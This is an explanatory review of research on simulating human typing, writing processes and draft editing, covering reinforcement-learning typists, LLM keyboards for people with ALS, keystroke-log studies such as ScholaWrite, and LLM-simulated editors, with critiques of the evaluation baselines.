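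Working memory tracks how certain the typist is about the text, how correct the text seems and how complete the word is. Completeness is the share of letters typed multiplied by the certainty. After "prob", with a certainty of 0.9, the completeness of "problem" is 4/7 × 0.9, or about 0.51. Completeness matters because a suggestion saves less typing as the word nears its end. When Li and Feit removed completeness, the simulated typist looked at the suggestion list earlier, after 21% of the letters instead of 35%, and spent more time looking at it.

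The simulated typist spells words one syllable at a time, based on a theory that people prepare the spelling of the next syllable while still writing the current one. Each syllable adds 50 milliseconds, and the supervisor receives the distance to the next syllable boundary. The typist may also misspell a word, with a probability that depends on the word's frequency and the typist's knowledge of the language. Word suggestions can therefore help with spelling too, since the list shows how to spell the word.

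The simulated typist can look at the keyboard, the text or the suggestion list, and each shift between them takes 200 milliseconds. Looking at the keyboard makes the finger more accurate, and looking at the text reveals errors. The typist can find out whether the list contains the intended word only by looking at it, and this information expires when the eyes move away, because the list changes with the next letter. Rare words take longer to recognize, so a typist who looks too briefly can miss a word that is in the list.

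The finger can type the next letter, delete one, pick a suggestion or wait. It produces the same kinds of slips as Typoist's, along with lapses and mistakes. At each step, the supervisor chooses where to look, what the finger does and how fast it moves. The supervisor receives a reward only when the word is finished, so during training it has to learn which earlier glances and key presses were worthwhile.

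At first the model picked suggestions almost at random and received no reward. Li and Feit solved this by initially allowing only suggestions similar to the target word, then relaxing the restriction later in training.

### When a suggestion is worth picking

The reward for a word has three parts:

$$R = (1 - UER^{\beta}) - \gamma\frac{T}{W_L} + P_S\,\mathbb{I}_{pick}$$

The first part rewards accuracy. *UER* is the uncorrected error rate, the Levenshtein distance from the target word per character, and β sets how strongly errors count. A perfect word earns 1. Typing "methad" for "method" gives a *UER* of 1/6 and earns 0.83 if β = 1 or 0.59 if β = 0.5. The second part penalizes time. *T* is the total time spent on the word, $W_L$ is the number of letters in it, and γ sets how much time matters. In the last part, $\mathbb{I}_{pick}$ is 1 if the typist picked a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and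 $P_S$ is a bonus for picking one. Li and Feit call $P_S$ "suggestion reliance" and intend it to represent a person's liking for suggestions beyond any gain in speed or accuracy.

The bonus $P_S$ can determine whether picking a suggestion is worthwhile. Suppose a typist needs 200 milliseconds per key, has typed "prob" and could pick "problem" from the list. Typing the last three letters takes 600 milliseconds. Picking the suggestion takes 200 milliseconds for the gaze shift and 600 for the selection, which takes as long as three key presses, so it is 200 milliseconds slower than typing. With *T* in seconds, this raises the time penalty by γ × 0.2/7, or about 0.03γ. If the typist would have typed the last letters correctly anyway, picking the suggestion is better only when $P_S$ is larger than 0.03γ.

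The example also assumes that the word is in the list. If that happens with probability *p*, the average time saved by looking is

$$p\,(n - 3)\,k - g$$

where *n* is the number of letters the suggestion replaces, *k* is the time per key and *g* is the time for the gaze shift. Replacing three letters never saves time, however slowly the person types. Replacing six letters at 200 milliseconds per key saves time only if the word is in the list more than a third of the time. The true threshold is higher, since the formula leaves out the time needed to read the list and look back at the keys.

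Slower typists have more to gain from word suggestions. When the word is certain to be in the list, picking a suggestion that replaces four letters takes as long as typing them at 200 milliseconds per key, about the pace of the four fastest people in Li and Feit's eye-tracking data. People who typed with one finger averaged about 330 milliseconds per character, so the same suggestion would save them about 130 milliseconds. They picked suggestions for 23% of words, compared with 13% for people using two thumbs. People without autocorrection also picked suggestions more often than people with it (23% compared with 15%), perhaps because a suggestion can repair a typo as well as finish a word.

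Even so, speed can't be the whole reason people use suggestions. On average, they checked the list without picking anything for 38% of words and picked a suggestion for about half as many, so most checks took time without saving any typing. Some of those checks may have had another purpose, such as confirming a spelling. An earlier study by Florian Lehmann and colleagues (2023) also found that people choose suggestions despite typing more slowly with them.

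### How closely WSTypist matches people

The table compares WSTypist with the human averages, and with a version that gets no bonus for picking suggestions.

| Measure | People | WSTypist | WSTypist without $P_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a suggestion picked | 18% | 19% | 7% |
| Words with the list checked but nothing picked | 38% | 41% | 20% |
| Looking time spent on the list | 20% | 17% | 8% |
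| Looking time spent on the keyboard | 36% | 41% | 68% |
| Keystrokes saved | 14% | 15% | 5% |
| Words per minute | 42.65 | 38.40 | 39.29 |

The full version comes close to people on most measures but types about 10% too slowly. Without the bonus, it uses suggestions much less than people do and types slightly faster, as expected from the arithmetic above.

$P_S$ would account for any benefit of suggestions that the rest of the model leaves out, such as less physical effort, so the comparison doesn't establish that people get satisfaction from using them. Li and Feit also note that without the bonus, the program has trouble learning during training that suggestions can help, so part of the drop to 7% may reflect that difficulty. The bonus is large, because after preliminary tests they restricted $P_S$ to between 0.5 and 0.7, so picking a suggestion earns at least half as much as typing a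 word perfectly.

The close match is also less impressive than it looks, because Li and Feit chose the model's five personal parameters (for memory, finger, vision, linguistic knowledge and suggestion reliance) to make its behavior resemble the human data on these same kinds of measures. The match shows that the model can behave like the average person in the data, but not that it would have predicted that behavior beforehand.

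Li and Feit emphasize that every measure falls within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a loose criterion when people differ as much as they do here. For picked suggestions, it allows anything from 7% to 29% of words, so even the version without the bonus would meet it. Among people typing with two thumbs, the average was 13% and the standard deviation 17 points, so a simulated typist that never picked a suggestion would also meet it.

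Li and Feit fitted the model separately to the four fastest and the four slowest people. The simulated fast typists correctly relied less on suggestions than the simulated slow ones, but they typed at 48 words per minute, while the real fast typists averaged 59. The real slow typists pressed backspace 0.14 times per character, and the simulated ones 0.08 times. These are averages for small groups, so they don't test whether the model can match a particular person.

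Some results are more convincing because they did not come directly from the fitting. Like people, the model picked suggestions most often for words of up to about six letters and less often for longer ones. Li and Feit attribute the decline to the suggestion software, which, like real keyboards, is less accurate for long words. The model also used suggestions in all six ways that Lehmann and colleagues had observed in people. Of its picks, 57% completed a word, 23% corrected an error, and 14% came before it had typed any letters. The rest added a capital or an apostrophe, or supplied a similar word for the model to modify. A further test would be to check whether people use the six strategies in similar proportions.

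### Trying out new keyboards

Li and Feit simulated four changes to the keyboard. For three of them, they further trained four copies of the model fitted to average behavior on the changed keyboard, in smaller steps than before, until the copies' behavior settled. This is meant to represent an experienced user gradually getting used to an update. For the fourth change, which involved capital letters, they trained four new copies on an ordinary keyboard before changing it.

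More accurate word suggestions did not always make the simulated typists faster, contrary to what Li and Feit expected. Accuracy here means the chance that the right word appears in the list before the typist finishes typing it. Li and Feit varied it from 20% to 80%, and whenever the word appeared, it did so after a little over half its letters. As accuracy rose, the typists picked more suggestions, but they also made more fruitless checks, looking at the list when the word wasn't there. At 80%, these checks jumped and typing speed fell, because the typists relied on the list but couldn't tell when it would lack the word. With perfect accuracy, fruitless checks almost vanished and speed clearly rose. Li and Feit conclude that 60% to 70% is the best compromise, and that a more accurate algorithm may be worth releasing only if it gets well beyond 80%.

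The mechanism is plausible, but the drop in speed may depend on how the model represents preferences. The bonus for picking a suggestion stays the same however often the list lacks the word the typist wants. A real person who kept failing to find the right word might lose interest in the list, or might learn which kinds of words it usually gets right. Li and Feit name trust and frustration as factors to add. This simulation alone is not a good enough reason to hold back a better algorithm.

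The simulated typists reached 39.9 words per minute when the software ranked longer words higher and 36.3 when it ranked shorter words higher, with overall accuracy nearly unchanged. They saved 17% and 10% of keystrokes, respectively. This follows from the break-even arithmetic, since accepting a long word usually saves more letters.

The third case was about capital letters. Some people type "friday" and count on the suggestion list to supply "Friday". Li and Feit trained the model on a vocabulary in which nearly half the words had capitals, then varied how reliably the keyboard suggested the capitalized form. With the most support, the simulated typists left out the capital 78% of the time, compared with 72% on the ordinary keyboard and 62% with the least support. They were slightly faster with the least support (37.1 words per minute) than on the ordinary keyboard (36.3), although Li and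 Feit had also expected weak support to hurt performance.

In the last case, the top suggestion appeared inside the text field, where typists look anyway to check their work. Speed rose from 38.4 to 42.3 words per minute, and to 45.1 when typists could accept the suggestion with a key press. The number of gaze shifts per word fell from 1.18 to 0.74. Much of this gain follows from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that each gaze shift takes 200 milliseconds, so the typists saved about 90 milliseconds per word on eye movements, out of a total gain of about 145 milliseconds per five-letter word without the key press shortcut. The simulated typists could also ignore a suggestion in the text field without slowing down, whereas real people might find it distracting.

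Li and Feit did not test any of these four designs on people. They planned to build a prototype of the inline suggestions for a user test, and they state that simulations cannot replace user studies. Their claims are more cautious in the abstract of the version accepted for UIST 2026, a conference on user interface technology. They first wrote that the model reduces the need for "long-term user studies", but now limit this to studies "early in the exploratory design phase". They also now claim to reproduce "behavioral differences" rather than "individual differences". In the new abstract, they still describe the design cases as simulations of how users *might* adapt, and they mention no test of the predictions on users.

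### Simulated and real users of an LLM keyboard

When an LLM supplies the suggestions, a single selection can enter a whole sentence. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan et al., 2024) presents SpeakFaster, a system for people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech. Many of them type by looking at keys on a screen, usually at less than 10 words per minute. With SpeakFaster, the user types only the first letter of each word. From "ishpitb" and the conversation so far, a fine-tuned LLM might include "I saw him play in the bedroom" in its top five suggestions. If the right sentence isn't there, the user can spell out part of a word or, if only one word is wrong, have a second LLM suggest others that start with the same letter.

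Cai and colleagues simulated typing on their keyboard before testing it on people. The keyboard used LLMs, while the simulated user followed fixed rules. It typed the first letter of each word and picked the right sentence if it appeared. Otherwise it took the closest suggestion and added letters to the first wrong word until the right sentence appeared or only one wrong word remained, which it then tried to replace. The simulated user never made a typo, overlooked the right sentence or changed its mind. It saved 66% of key presses and taps, compared with 48% for an equally perfect user of an ordinary predictive keyboard. In about two-thirds of cases, the initials alone were enough to produce the right sentence.

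Nineteen people then used the system on a phone, copying their side of a scripted dialogue in one part of the study and writing their own replies in the other. For the scripted sentences, the savings predicted by the simulation correlated at 0.905 with the average savings people achieved. For the unscripted ones, the correlation was 0.636. People mostly saved less than predicted in both parts. This is compatible with a high correlation, which shows only that sentences with larger predicted savings tended to have larger actual savings.

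The result for unscripted dialogue was probably weaker partly because people were composing as they typed. The simulation started from the sentence each person finally sent, so it could not include anything they had typed and abandoned. Some people used more key presses than typing the sentence in full would have taken, although the simulation had predicted a saving. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because many people typed each scripted sentence and their individual errors averaged out, whereas an unscripted sentence normally had only one author.

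The simulation predicted saved key presses well, but it counted actions rather than time, so it did not predict speed. People typed 13% faster with SpeakFaster on scripted dialogue and 10% slower on unscripted dialogue. The data could not rule out that the gain was zero, but the difference between the two kinds of dialogue was clear. The pause between key presses grew by 52% when people were copying and by 87% when they had to decide what to say. Choosing among the proposed sentences took about two seconds for the shortest ones and more than four seconds for those of eight words or more, which is enough time to type many letters on a phone.

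The balance is different when every key press is slow. One man with ALS, typing with his eyes, took more than 3.5 seconds per key. SpeakFaster raised his speed on scripted dialogue from 4.05 to 6.54 words per minute. A second man averaged 10.4 words per minute with it in test conversations, compared with 8.1 in his everyday typing. These are only two people, and the first had practiced for about four hours. Unlike the flowchart, the first man sometimes missed the right suggestion. The simulation predicted that the right replacement for a wrong word would be available 71% of the time on scripted dialogue, but he found and chose it only 58% of the time.

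Yang and Kristensson built such failings into their simulated user. They also study communication devices for people who can't speak, and they extend the keystroke-level model to keyboards that suggest whole sentences. At each step, the simulated user may overlook a useful prediction, press the wrong key and have to correct it, or lose time to an interruption. The user also follows a strategy, such as checking the suggestions only for words of at least four letters and giving up after two more letters. The researchers run many combinations of strategies to see which ones save time and by how much.

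For a simulated disabled user with Koester and Levine's timings, word predictions increased typing speed by up to 9.6 words per minute over letter-by-letter typing, provided the user performed perfectly. When the user made errors in 10% of actions, overlooked one useful prediction in ten and was interrupted in half the sentences, the best strategies added only 3 to 5 words per minute. The strategies that saved the most key presses were not the fastest, because they required too much reading. Errors mattered more than overlooked predictions, so for some users a keyboard that prevents errors may help more than a better language model.

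Yang and Kristensson's simulation models the keyboard crudely. It gives the right sentence a fixed 44% chance of appearing at each check, a figure they measured on an existing communication system. They discuss LLMs such as GPT-4, but the simulation doesn't run one. After three checks, the chance that the sentence has appeared at least once is 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, but in practice a sentence that the software fails to predict at first is probably unusual and likely to stay hard to predict.

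To test the model, Yang and Kristensson had eight people without disabilities type 100 sentences each. The first participant typed 27 words per minute. The imperfect simulated user typed 25, and the error-free version typed 48. The simulations of the other participants improved similarly. Errors and hesitation therefore explain much of why earlier simulations were too optimistic. But the researchers took each person's error rate, key speed and other parameters from the same typing session they then simulated. A stronger test would estimate the parameters from half the sentences and predict the speed on the other half.

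One of those parameters is also hard to interpret. The software counted an interruption whenever someone paused for longer than it should take to type a key and read the suggestions. For four of the eight people, this gave more than one interruption per sentence, although the model allows at most one. It seems unlikely that something disturbed them in every sentence, so some of these pauses were probably moments of thought, which the model has no other way to represent.

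## Planning, drafting and revising over time

Someone writing a report also has to decide when to stop and think, which paragraph to go back to and what to cut. Researchers study these decisions mostly with keystroke logs, which are timed records of every key press and deletion.

### The Flower and Hayes model

Most of this research uses a model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published around 1980. They studied people who thought aloud as they wrote, and divided writing into three main processes. In planning, the writer comes up with ideas, organizes them and sets goals. In translating, the writer turns the ideas into sentences. In reviewing, the writer evaluates the text and revises it. Any of these processes can interrupt any other, so they don't follow a fixed order. Someone halfway through a sentence may notice that two points are in the wrong order, replan the paragraph and then finish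 the sentence.

Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, no longer treats planning and revising as separate processes. Writing an outline involves proposing ideas, judging them, putting them into words and typing them, and revising a sentence takes much the same steps. On this view, planning and revising are purposes that writing can serve, and the same key presses could serve either. Hayes also added transcription to his model. This is the physical work of getting words down, and it is the part of writing that simulated typists cover. He had assumed that adults do it too automatically for it to matter, until experiments showed that it competes with the rest of writing for mental resources.

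### What pauses, bursts and deletions show

In *IRIS*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a text editor that applies the Flower and Hayes model to a keystroke log as the person types. It uses simple rules adapted from earlier research. A long pause before a burst of typing counts as planning, fast typing with few pauses as translating, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. The editor treats a revision as local if it is close to where the person was typing, and as global if it is far away or involves punctuation.

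Suppose a writer pauses for eight seconds, types "The results were surprising" without stopping, then deletes the last word and types "mixed". Under the rules, the pause would count as planning, the typing as translating and the deletion as reviewing. The annotators of *ScholaWrite*, the collection of scholars' keystrokes, would have put the typing and the deletion under one label, because they counted any changes made before a sentence was complete as part of producing it. One of the writers who tried IRIS took the same view of her own log, saying that she was testing out words more than editing.

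Pauses are no easier to interpret. Another IRIS user wondered how much of the time marked as planning was procrastination. The position of a pause helps a little in identifying its cause. *TypeShift* shows a native Russian speaker typing the English word "these" with an unusually long pause before the first letter and ordinary pauses between the remaining letters. This fits the idea that the first pause includes finding the word, while the later ones depend on motor skill.

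Writers may also be planning when they don't pause. In the traditional view, they plan a stretch of text during a pause and then type it out. In *Typing in tandem*, Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025) argue that by default people plan the next words while typing the current ones. They turned both views into statistical models and compared them on six sets of keystroke data. *General stages of language planning*, a set of slides on this comparison, reports that the data contain over 5 million keystrokes from 967 people. In the slides, the serial models, in which planning comes before typing, draw the times between keystrokes from one distribution. The parallel model, in which planning and typing overlap, draws them from a mixture of two distributions. The two distributions seem to represent fluent typing and moments when planning has fallen behind. If Roeser and colleagues are right, people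 can do plenty of planning during a fast burst of typing, and a program that plans only during pauses would not work the way writers do, even if its pauses looked realistic.

Logs are better for telling whole tasks apart, such as composing and copying. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* (2018) compared people retyping an article, drafting an essay and editing that essay in a later session. People typed rather slowly when copying, seldom paused for long except between words, presumably while reading the source, and corrected only nearby text. When drafting, they typed more fluently but backspaced a lot and paused longer between words and sentences.

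Typing speed alone is an unreliable sign of what kind of writing task someone is doing. In 2019, Conijn, Roeser and van Zaanen found that the average time between keystrokes was stable across tasks. The number of words, the amount of revision and the total time differed between tasks in both of their datasets. The pauses between words and sentences differed only between copying and academic writing.

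*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports that the length of a pause also correlates more strongly with the complexity of the text that follows it when people compose than when they copy. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, where complexity could be measured by trigram surprisal or grammatical depth. This is a step toward a typing counterpart of the results on reading, although it doesn't give the added pause in milliseconds per bit of surprisal. The two figures also come from different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect who was typing and on what device.

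Even people can disagree about how to label a writing log. For *Decoding the End-to-end Writing Trajectory in Scholarly Manuscripts* (2023), Koo, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recorded four people who each spent half an hour describing their research plans. Two annotators labeled each of three logs. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, their agreement was about 97 and 98 on two of the logs and 0.8 on the third. The writer of the third log had composed the text from start to finish in clean English, without going back. One annotator labeled this planning because it was a first draft, and the other labeled it translating because the paragraphs looked finished. Koo and colleagues point out that the next few hours of writing might have settled the question. If the writer had gone back and expanded each paragraph, the first pass would have been a plan.

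### Five papers over four months

That study was a pilot for ScholaWrite, which followed ten computer science graduate students at an American university as they wrote five papers over four months. A browser extension for Overleaf, an online editor, compared the visible text with the previous version each time someone released a key. It recorded 61,504 writing actions, each with the text before and after it. Two of the researchers then labeled each action with one of 15 intentions, which fall into three groups based on Flower and Hayes.

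| Group | Intentions | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Generating ideas, organizing ideas, planning sections | 10% |
| Implementation | Producing text, inserting objects such as figures, adding citations, cross-references and formatting commands | 65% |
| Revision | Clarity, coherence, structure, fluency, style, scientific accuracy, visual formatting | 25% |

Producing text makes up 57.4% of actions but about 40% of the time. Revising for clarity is the next most common action, at 11.5%.

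The students switched activities often, with three or more intentions in 57% of working sessions. After generating ideas, they produced text next 52% of the time, and after producing text, they most often revised for clarity (20%). Between the first and last thirds of the projects, the number of stretches spent revising for clarity rose from 43 to 99, while the number spent producing text hardly changed (221 and 227). The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. An LLM that writes a paper from top to bottom does not reproduce this switching or revision.

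The sample is only five papers, and they differ a lot. Producing text accounts for 48% of the actions on one paper and 77% on another. One paper, which nine of the students contributed to, accounts for 44% of all the actions and three-quarters of those labeled as generating ideas. The log also leaves out any planning the students did on paper, in conversation or in another program, so the 10% for planning is probably too low.

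### Predicting the next intention

ScholaWrite used these records to test language models in three ways. In the first, a model received the text as it stood just before an edit and had to identify which of the 15 intentions was behind the edit.

The score was a weighted F1. For a given intention, precision *P* is the share of the model's guesses of that intention that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of its actual occurrences that the model catches. F1 combines the two:

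$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The weighted F1 is the average over all the intentions, with each one counting in proportion to how often it occurs.

GPT-5, given only the definitions of the intentions, scored 0.41. BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older language models, scored 0.64 after fine-tuning on the data.

A program that ignored the text and always guessed "producing text" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.42, if the test set has the same mix of intentions as the full data. It would be right 57.4% of the time, so its precision for that intention would be 0.574. Its recall would be 1, because it would never miss a case, and its F1 would be 2 × 0.574 / 1.574, or 0.73. Its F1 for the other 14 intentions would be zero, so the weighted F1 would be 0.574 × 0.73. GPT-5's score of 0.41 is no better. ScholaWrite's results tables don't include such a baseline, and without it 0.41 looks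 like partial success. However, GPT-5 wasn't told how common each intention was, and it may have caught some rare ones that the constant guess always misses.

The constant guess's score depends on the assumed mix of intentions. ScholaWrite kept at most 300 examples of each intention for its test on single edits. If it had done the same here, text production would have made up only about 9% of the cases, and always guessing it would have scored about 0.02. But BERT's reported score of 0.64 fits the full mix better, since its separate scores for the 15 intentions average 0.59 when weighted by the full mix and 0.51 when weighted by the capped one.

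The fine-tuned models clearly beat the constant guess, but they may have done so by recognizing passages from the training set rather than by learning how writers behave. ScholaWrite assigned actions to the training and test sets at random. Neighboring actions usually have almost the same text, and they usually have the same label because the annotators labeled whole spans of actions at once. Most test cases therefore probably had a near-copy in the training set. A model that relied on these near-copies could do well on the test set and fail on a new paper. Holding out one of the five papers would have been a better test.

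For the same reason, the score barely reflects the moments when a writer switches from one activity to another, which are rare among tens of thousands of actions but which a simulation has to get right. There is also some limit to how high a score could go, since the two annotators reached only 0.71 when compared with each other, even though they could see the text both before and after each edit.

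### Reproducing single edits

In the second test, the model received the text before an edit and the intention behind the edit, and had to produce the edited text. ScholaWrite compared the output with the student's text using BERTScore and the Levenshtein ratio, a similarity score based on Levenshtein distance that equals 1 for identical texts. Fine-tuning raised the ratio of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, from 0.64 to 0.98, and its BERTScore from 0.91 to 0.99.

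The obvious baseline here is to return the text unchanged. In one ScholaWrite example, the student changed "One important expct of studying a LLMs is" to "One important aspect of studying LLMs is". The first version has 44 characters, counting the two dots that follow it in the original, and turning it into the second takes five single-character edits. An unchanged copy would therefore score 1 − 5/44, or about 0.89.

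That is a single line, and the recorded text is everything visible in the editor. On average, an action added or deleted about three words. If 300 words were visible, an unchanged copy would score about 0.99, slightly above the fine-tuned model. This estimate is rough because the length of the visible text varies and a few large edits raise the average. ScholaWrite doesn't report this baseline either, so we can't tell from the 0.98 whether the model made the right edits or hardly any.

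The untuned model must have scored low because it rewrote much more than the students did when asked to make one small change. Fine-tuning taught the model to leave most of the text alone, as people do when they edit. Testing whether it also learned which words to change would require scoring only the words that the student or the model had altered.

The same problem affects a version of this test that covered whole working sessions. GPT-5's output matched the students' text less closely when a session was longer or mixed more intentions, which ScholaWrite attributes to the greater complexity of the work. But people change more text in a longer session, so an unchanged copy of the starting text would also match less closely.

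### A hundred rounds of writing alone

The third test comes closest to simulating a writer. ScholaWrite gave Llama-3.1-8B the abstract of a published paper and let it work alone for 100 rounds. In each round, the model chose an intention and edited the document accordingly, and the next round started from the edited version. ScholaWrite ran the test on four abstracts, using both Llama without extra training and a pair of fine-tuned copies, one to choose intentions and one to edit.

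The fine-tuned version used more of the 15 intentions (9.75 on average, compared with 6.75) and often alternated between implementation and revision, as the students had. The untuned version mostly stayed within one of the three groups. ScholaWrite concludes that fine-tuning made the process more human-like. But some of the switching came from the setup, because a new round began only when the model chose a different intention from the last one. Neither version could therefore spend two rounds in a row producing text, though this rule doesn't explain the difference between them because it applied to both.

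Fine-tuning made the text itself worse. Three native English-speaking graduate students compared the results without knowing which version was which. All three found the untuned version's final text more grammatical and more logical. On average, they judged that 38 of its 100 edits matched the stated intention, compared with 16 for the fine-tuned version. In one case, the fine-tuned version's stated intention was to generate ideas, but it deleted the abstract.

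The raters also judged which version's whole process looked more like a person's, and all three chose the untuned one. This contradicts ScholaWrite's conclusion, which relies on charts of the chosen intentions. Only about one in six of the fine-tuned version's edits matched their labels, so the charts are better evidence that the labels followed a human-like sequence than that the edits did.

### Recognizing the activity from the log

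Other researchers have used LLMs to work out what a person is doing at a given moment, usually so that an assistant can offer the right kind of help. For *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers to write a short story in Japanese in 40 minutes. When a writer stopped typing for ten seconds, the text editor displayed a prompt asking whether they were stuck. Those who were picked one of six processes from the Flower and Hayes model and described the difficulty aloud. The resulting 152 reports have the advantage of coming from the writers themselves.

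The logs differed between the processes. People who were setting goals had paused for a median of 76 seconds before reporting that they were stuck, compared with 12 seconds for those evaluating their text. In the two minutes before a report, people who said they were revising had deleted an average of 35 characters, fewer than the 41 deleted by those generating ideas, so a rule that treats deletions as a sign of reviewing would often be wrong.

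Yoshida and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, guess the reported process. The LLM received the document, a summary of recent activity (such as "writing speed is relatively high") and a description of how people tend to behave in each process. For comparison, they also tested the LLM without the activity summary and a small conventional model with only the log. The table gives accuracy and macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each process, with rare and common processes weighted equally. "Three processes" means planning, translating and reviewing.

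| Method | Accuracy, six processes | Accuracy, three processes | Macro F1, six | Macro F1, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with log and text | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| LLM with text only | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Small model with log only | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Always guessing the commonest process | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The last row was calculated from the published averages, whose decimals fit group sizes that add up to 152. These sizes imply that 81 of the reports were about generating ideas and 112 were about some form of planning. The accuracy of the LLM with the log was therefore barely higher than that of a constant guess when there were six processes to choose from, and five points higher when there were three. The F1 scores are more favorable to the LLM because they also reflect how well it recognized the rarer processes, which a constant guess always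 misses.

The log seemed to help, but the evidence is thin. On six processes, the gain from 0.47 to 0.54 amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 152. The descriptions of typical behavior in the prompt came from the same 152 reports, so the LLM had some information about the answers in advance. Part of what helped may simply have been knowing how late it was in the session, since reports of revising came after 36 minutes on average. A newer LLM might well do better, and testing on new writers would be fairer.

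Imperfect recognition of the writer's process can still be useful, because an assistant can offer several kinds of help at once and let the writer ignore them. In a further study, ten writers engaged more with the suggestions when the system took the inferred process into account. Other systems have an LLM interpret a log without scoring the interpretation against the writer's own account. In IRIS, fixed rules identify the processes and an LLM answers the writer's questions about the history, such as where they got stuck. Zhou and colleagues tried an early version with 14 writers and a later one with 11 writers over 74 sessions. In *Can You See Me Think?*, Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas (2025) had an LLM assess 52 student essays with and without keystroke logs and timed snapshots. The grades barely changed, but with the logs the feedback was better on structure and drew more on how the student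 had written the essay.

### From recognizing a process to producing one

Recognizing a writing activity means naming something a person has already done, so success at it would not show that an LLM can produce the activity itself. To do that, the LLM has to choose what to do next, do it at a plausible place and time, and end up with a sensible text. ScholaWrite's first test falls between recognition and production, because the model predicts an intention before seeing the edit but doesn't have to carry it out.

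The pattern of switches is fairly easy to imitate. A program could draw each activity at random from ScholaWrite's table of transitions, for example going from generating ideas to producing text 52% of the time. It would write no text, but on average it would switch between activities much as the students did. Switching is therefore good evidence of a simulated writing process only when the program's edits carry out the activities.

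Hayes wrote three programs that simulate how children compose, using explicit mechanisms and no language model. Each starts from a topic, such as a friend's name, and keeps adding comments from a small database until the text is long enough. In the simplest, a comment can become the next topic, so the text wanders. The second keeps to the original topic by rejecting or suppressing comments that stray from it. The third keeps a list of unfinished topics, so it can go into a subtopic and come back. Among children's essays, this third kind became the most common after sixth grade.

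Hayes argues that working programs are better specified than diagrams, since a program with a vague mechanism won't run. Unlike a fine-tuned LLM, his programs explain why one statement follows another. But the programs use ready-made statements, and they don't model pauses or a later round of revision.

An LLM could supply the wording that such programs lack, while a separate component decides which activity comes next, where in the document and for how long. That component would need a record of what the writer had already done. ScholaWrite suggests that the lack of such a record may be why its fine-tuned model got stuck. Each training example showed a single edit, with the text before and after it and the intention, whereas a person's edits build on one another. A model given only the current text can't tell, for example, that a student has just cut a paragraph and still needs to put it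 somewhere else.

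## How simulated and human writers edit a draft

Much everyday writing now starts from an LLM's draft, which a person then edits. This editing looks easier to simulate than writing a paper over several months, because the starting text is fixed, the job takes minutes, and a researcher can measure how far the result departs from the draft. But a simulated editor still has to decide whether the draft needs changing and when to stop, and LLMs tend to change too much.

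### Learning from a simulated editor

One widely used test with simulated editors came from research on writing assistants. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) presented PRELUDE, a framework for assistants that infer a user's preferences from the user's corrections. For example, if a user keeps turning the assistant's paragraphs into bullet points, the user probably wants bullet points, so the assistant should start with them next time.

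In each round, the user supplies a document, the assistant writes a summary of it or an email based on it, and the user edits the result. The cost of the round is the Levenshtein distance Δ, counted in tokens, between the assistant's text $y_t$ and the edited version $y_t'$. The assistant tries to keep the total cost over all *T* rounds as low as possible:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y_t')$$

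Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of each task for every method they compared, which would be a lot to ask of a person, so they had GPT-4 play the user. The simulated user had a different preference for each kind of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. The assistant, also GPT-4, could not see the preferences or a label for the kind of document.

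GPT-4 simulated the user in two steps. It first answered a yes-or-no question about whether the text suited someone with the given preference, then edited the text only if the answer was no. Without the first step, GPT-4 always changed something, even when the text already had the right style.

In CIPHER, the learning method that Gao and colleagues proposed, an LLM compares the text before and after a substantial edit and writes a short description of what the user seems to want. For a new document, the software looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

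As a small check, three people also edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from an assistant that knew the true preference. Like GPT-4, they received the preference as an instruction and had to leave a suitable text alone. The table gives the average number of tokens changed per summary, calculated from the published totals. The calculation assumes that both totals count tokens and that people saw ten summaries of each kind, which fits the published percentages.

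| Editor | Summaries by CIPHER | Summaries by the assistant that knew the preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 165 | 33 |
| People | 21 | 10 |

This comparison is rough because the two rows cover different summaries and GPT-4's average for CIPHER includes early rounds, when CIPHER had learned very little. But the assistant in the last column had nothing to learn, and GPT-4 still changed its summaries about three times as much as people did. The simulation also made CIPHER look further from the ideal. GPT-4 edited CIPHER's summaries five times as much as the better-informed assistant's, while people edited them about twice as much. Three people from the researchers' own network are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from the yes-or-no step.

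### The influence of a ready-made draft

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) objects to having the user edit a draft, because keeping the draft's length, structure and order of points is less work than changing them. The edited text may therefore stay close to the draft even if the user would have written something quite different. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to stay near the starting point they are given.

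Their example is a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. The assistant wrongly assumes that the user likes a question-and-answer format, so it writes the summary under four questions. The user, who wants a style for young children, simplifies the wording and calls the hot dog "yummy" but keeps all four questions. When asked to summarize the article from scratch, the same user writes two ordinary paragraphs. An assistant that learned from the edited version could easily infer that the user does like the question-and-answer format.

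The user in this example was also an LLM, so the example shows that a draft can influence a simulated editor, but not how strongly drafts influence people. The effect could well be stronger in people, who get tired and have other things to do.

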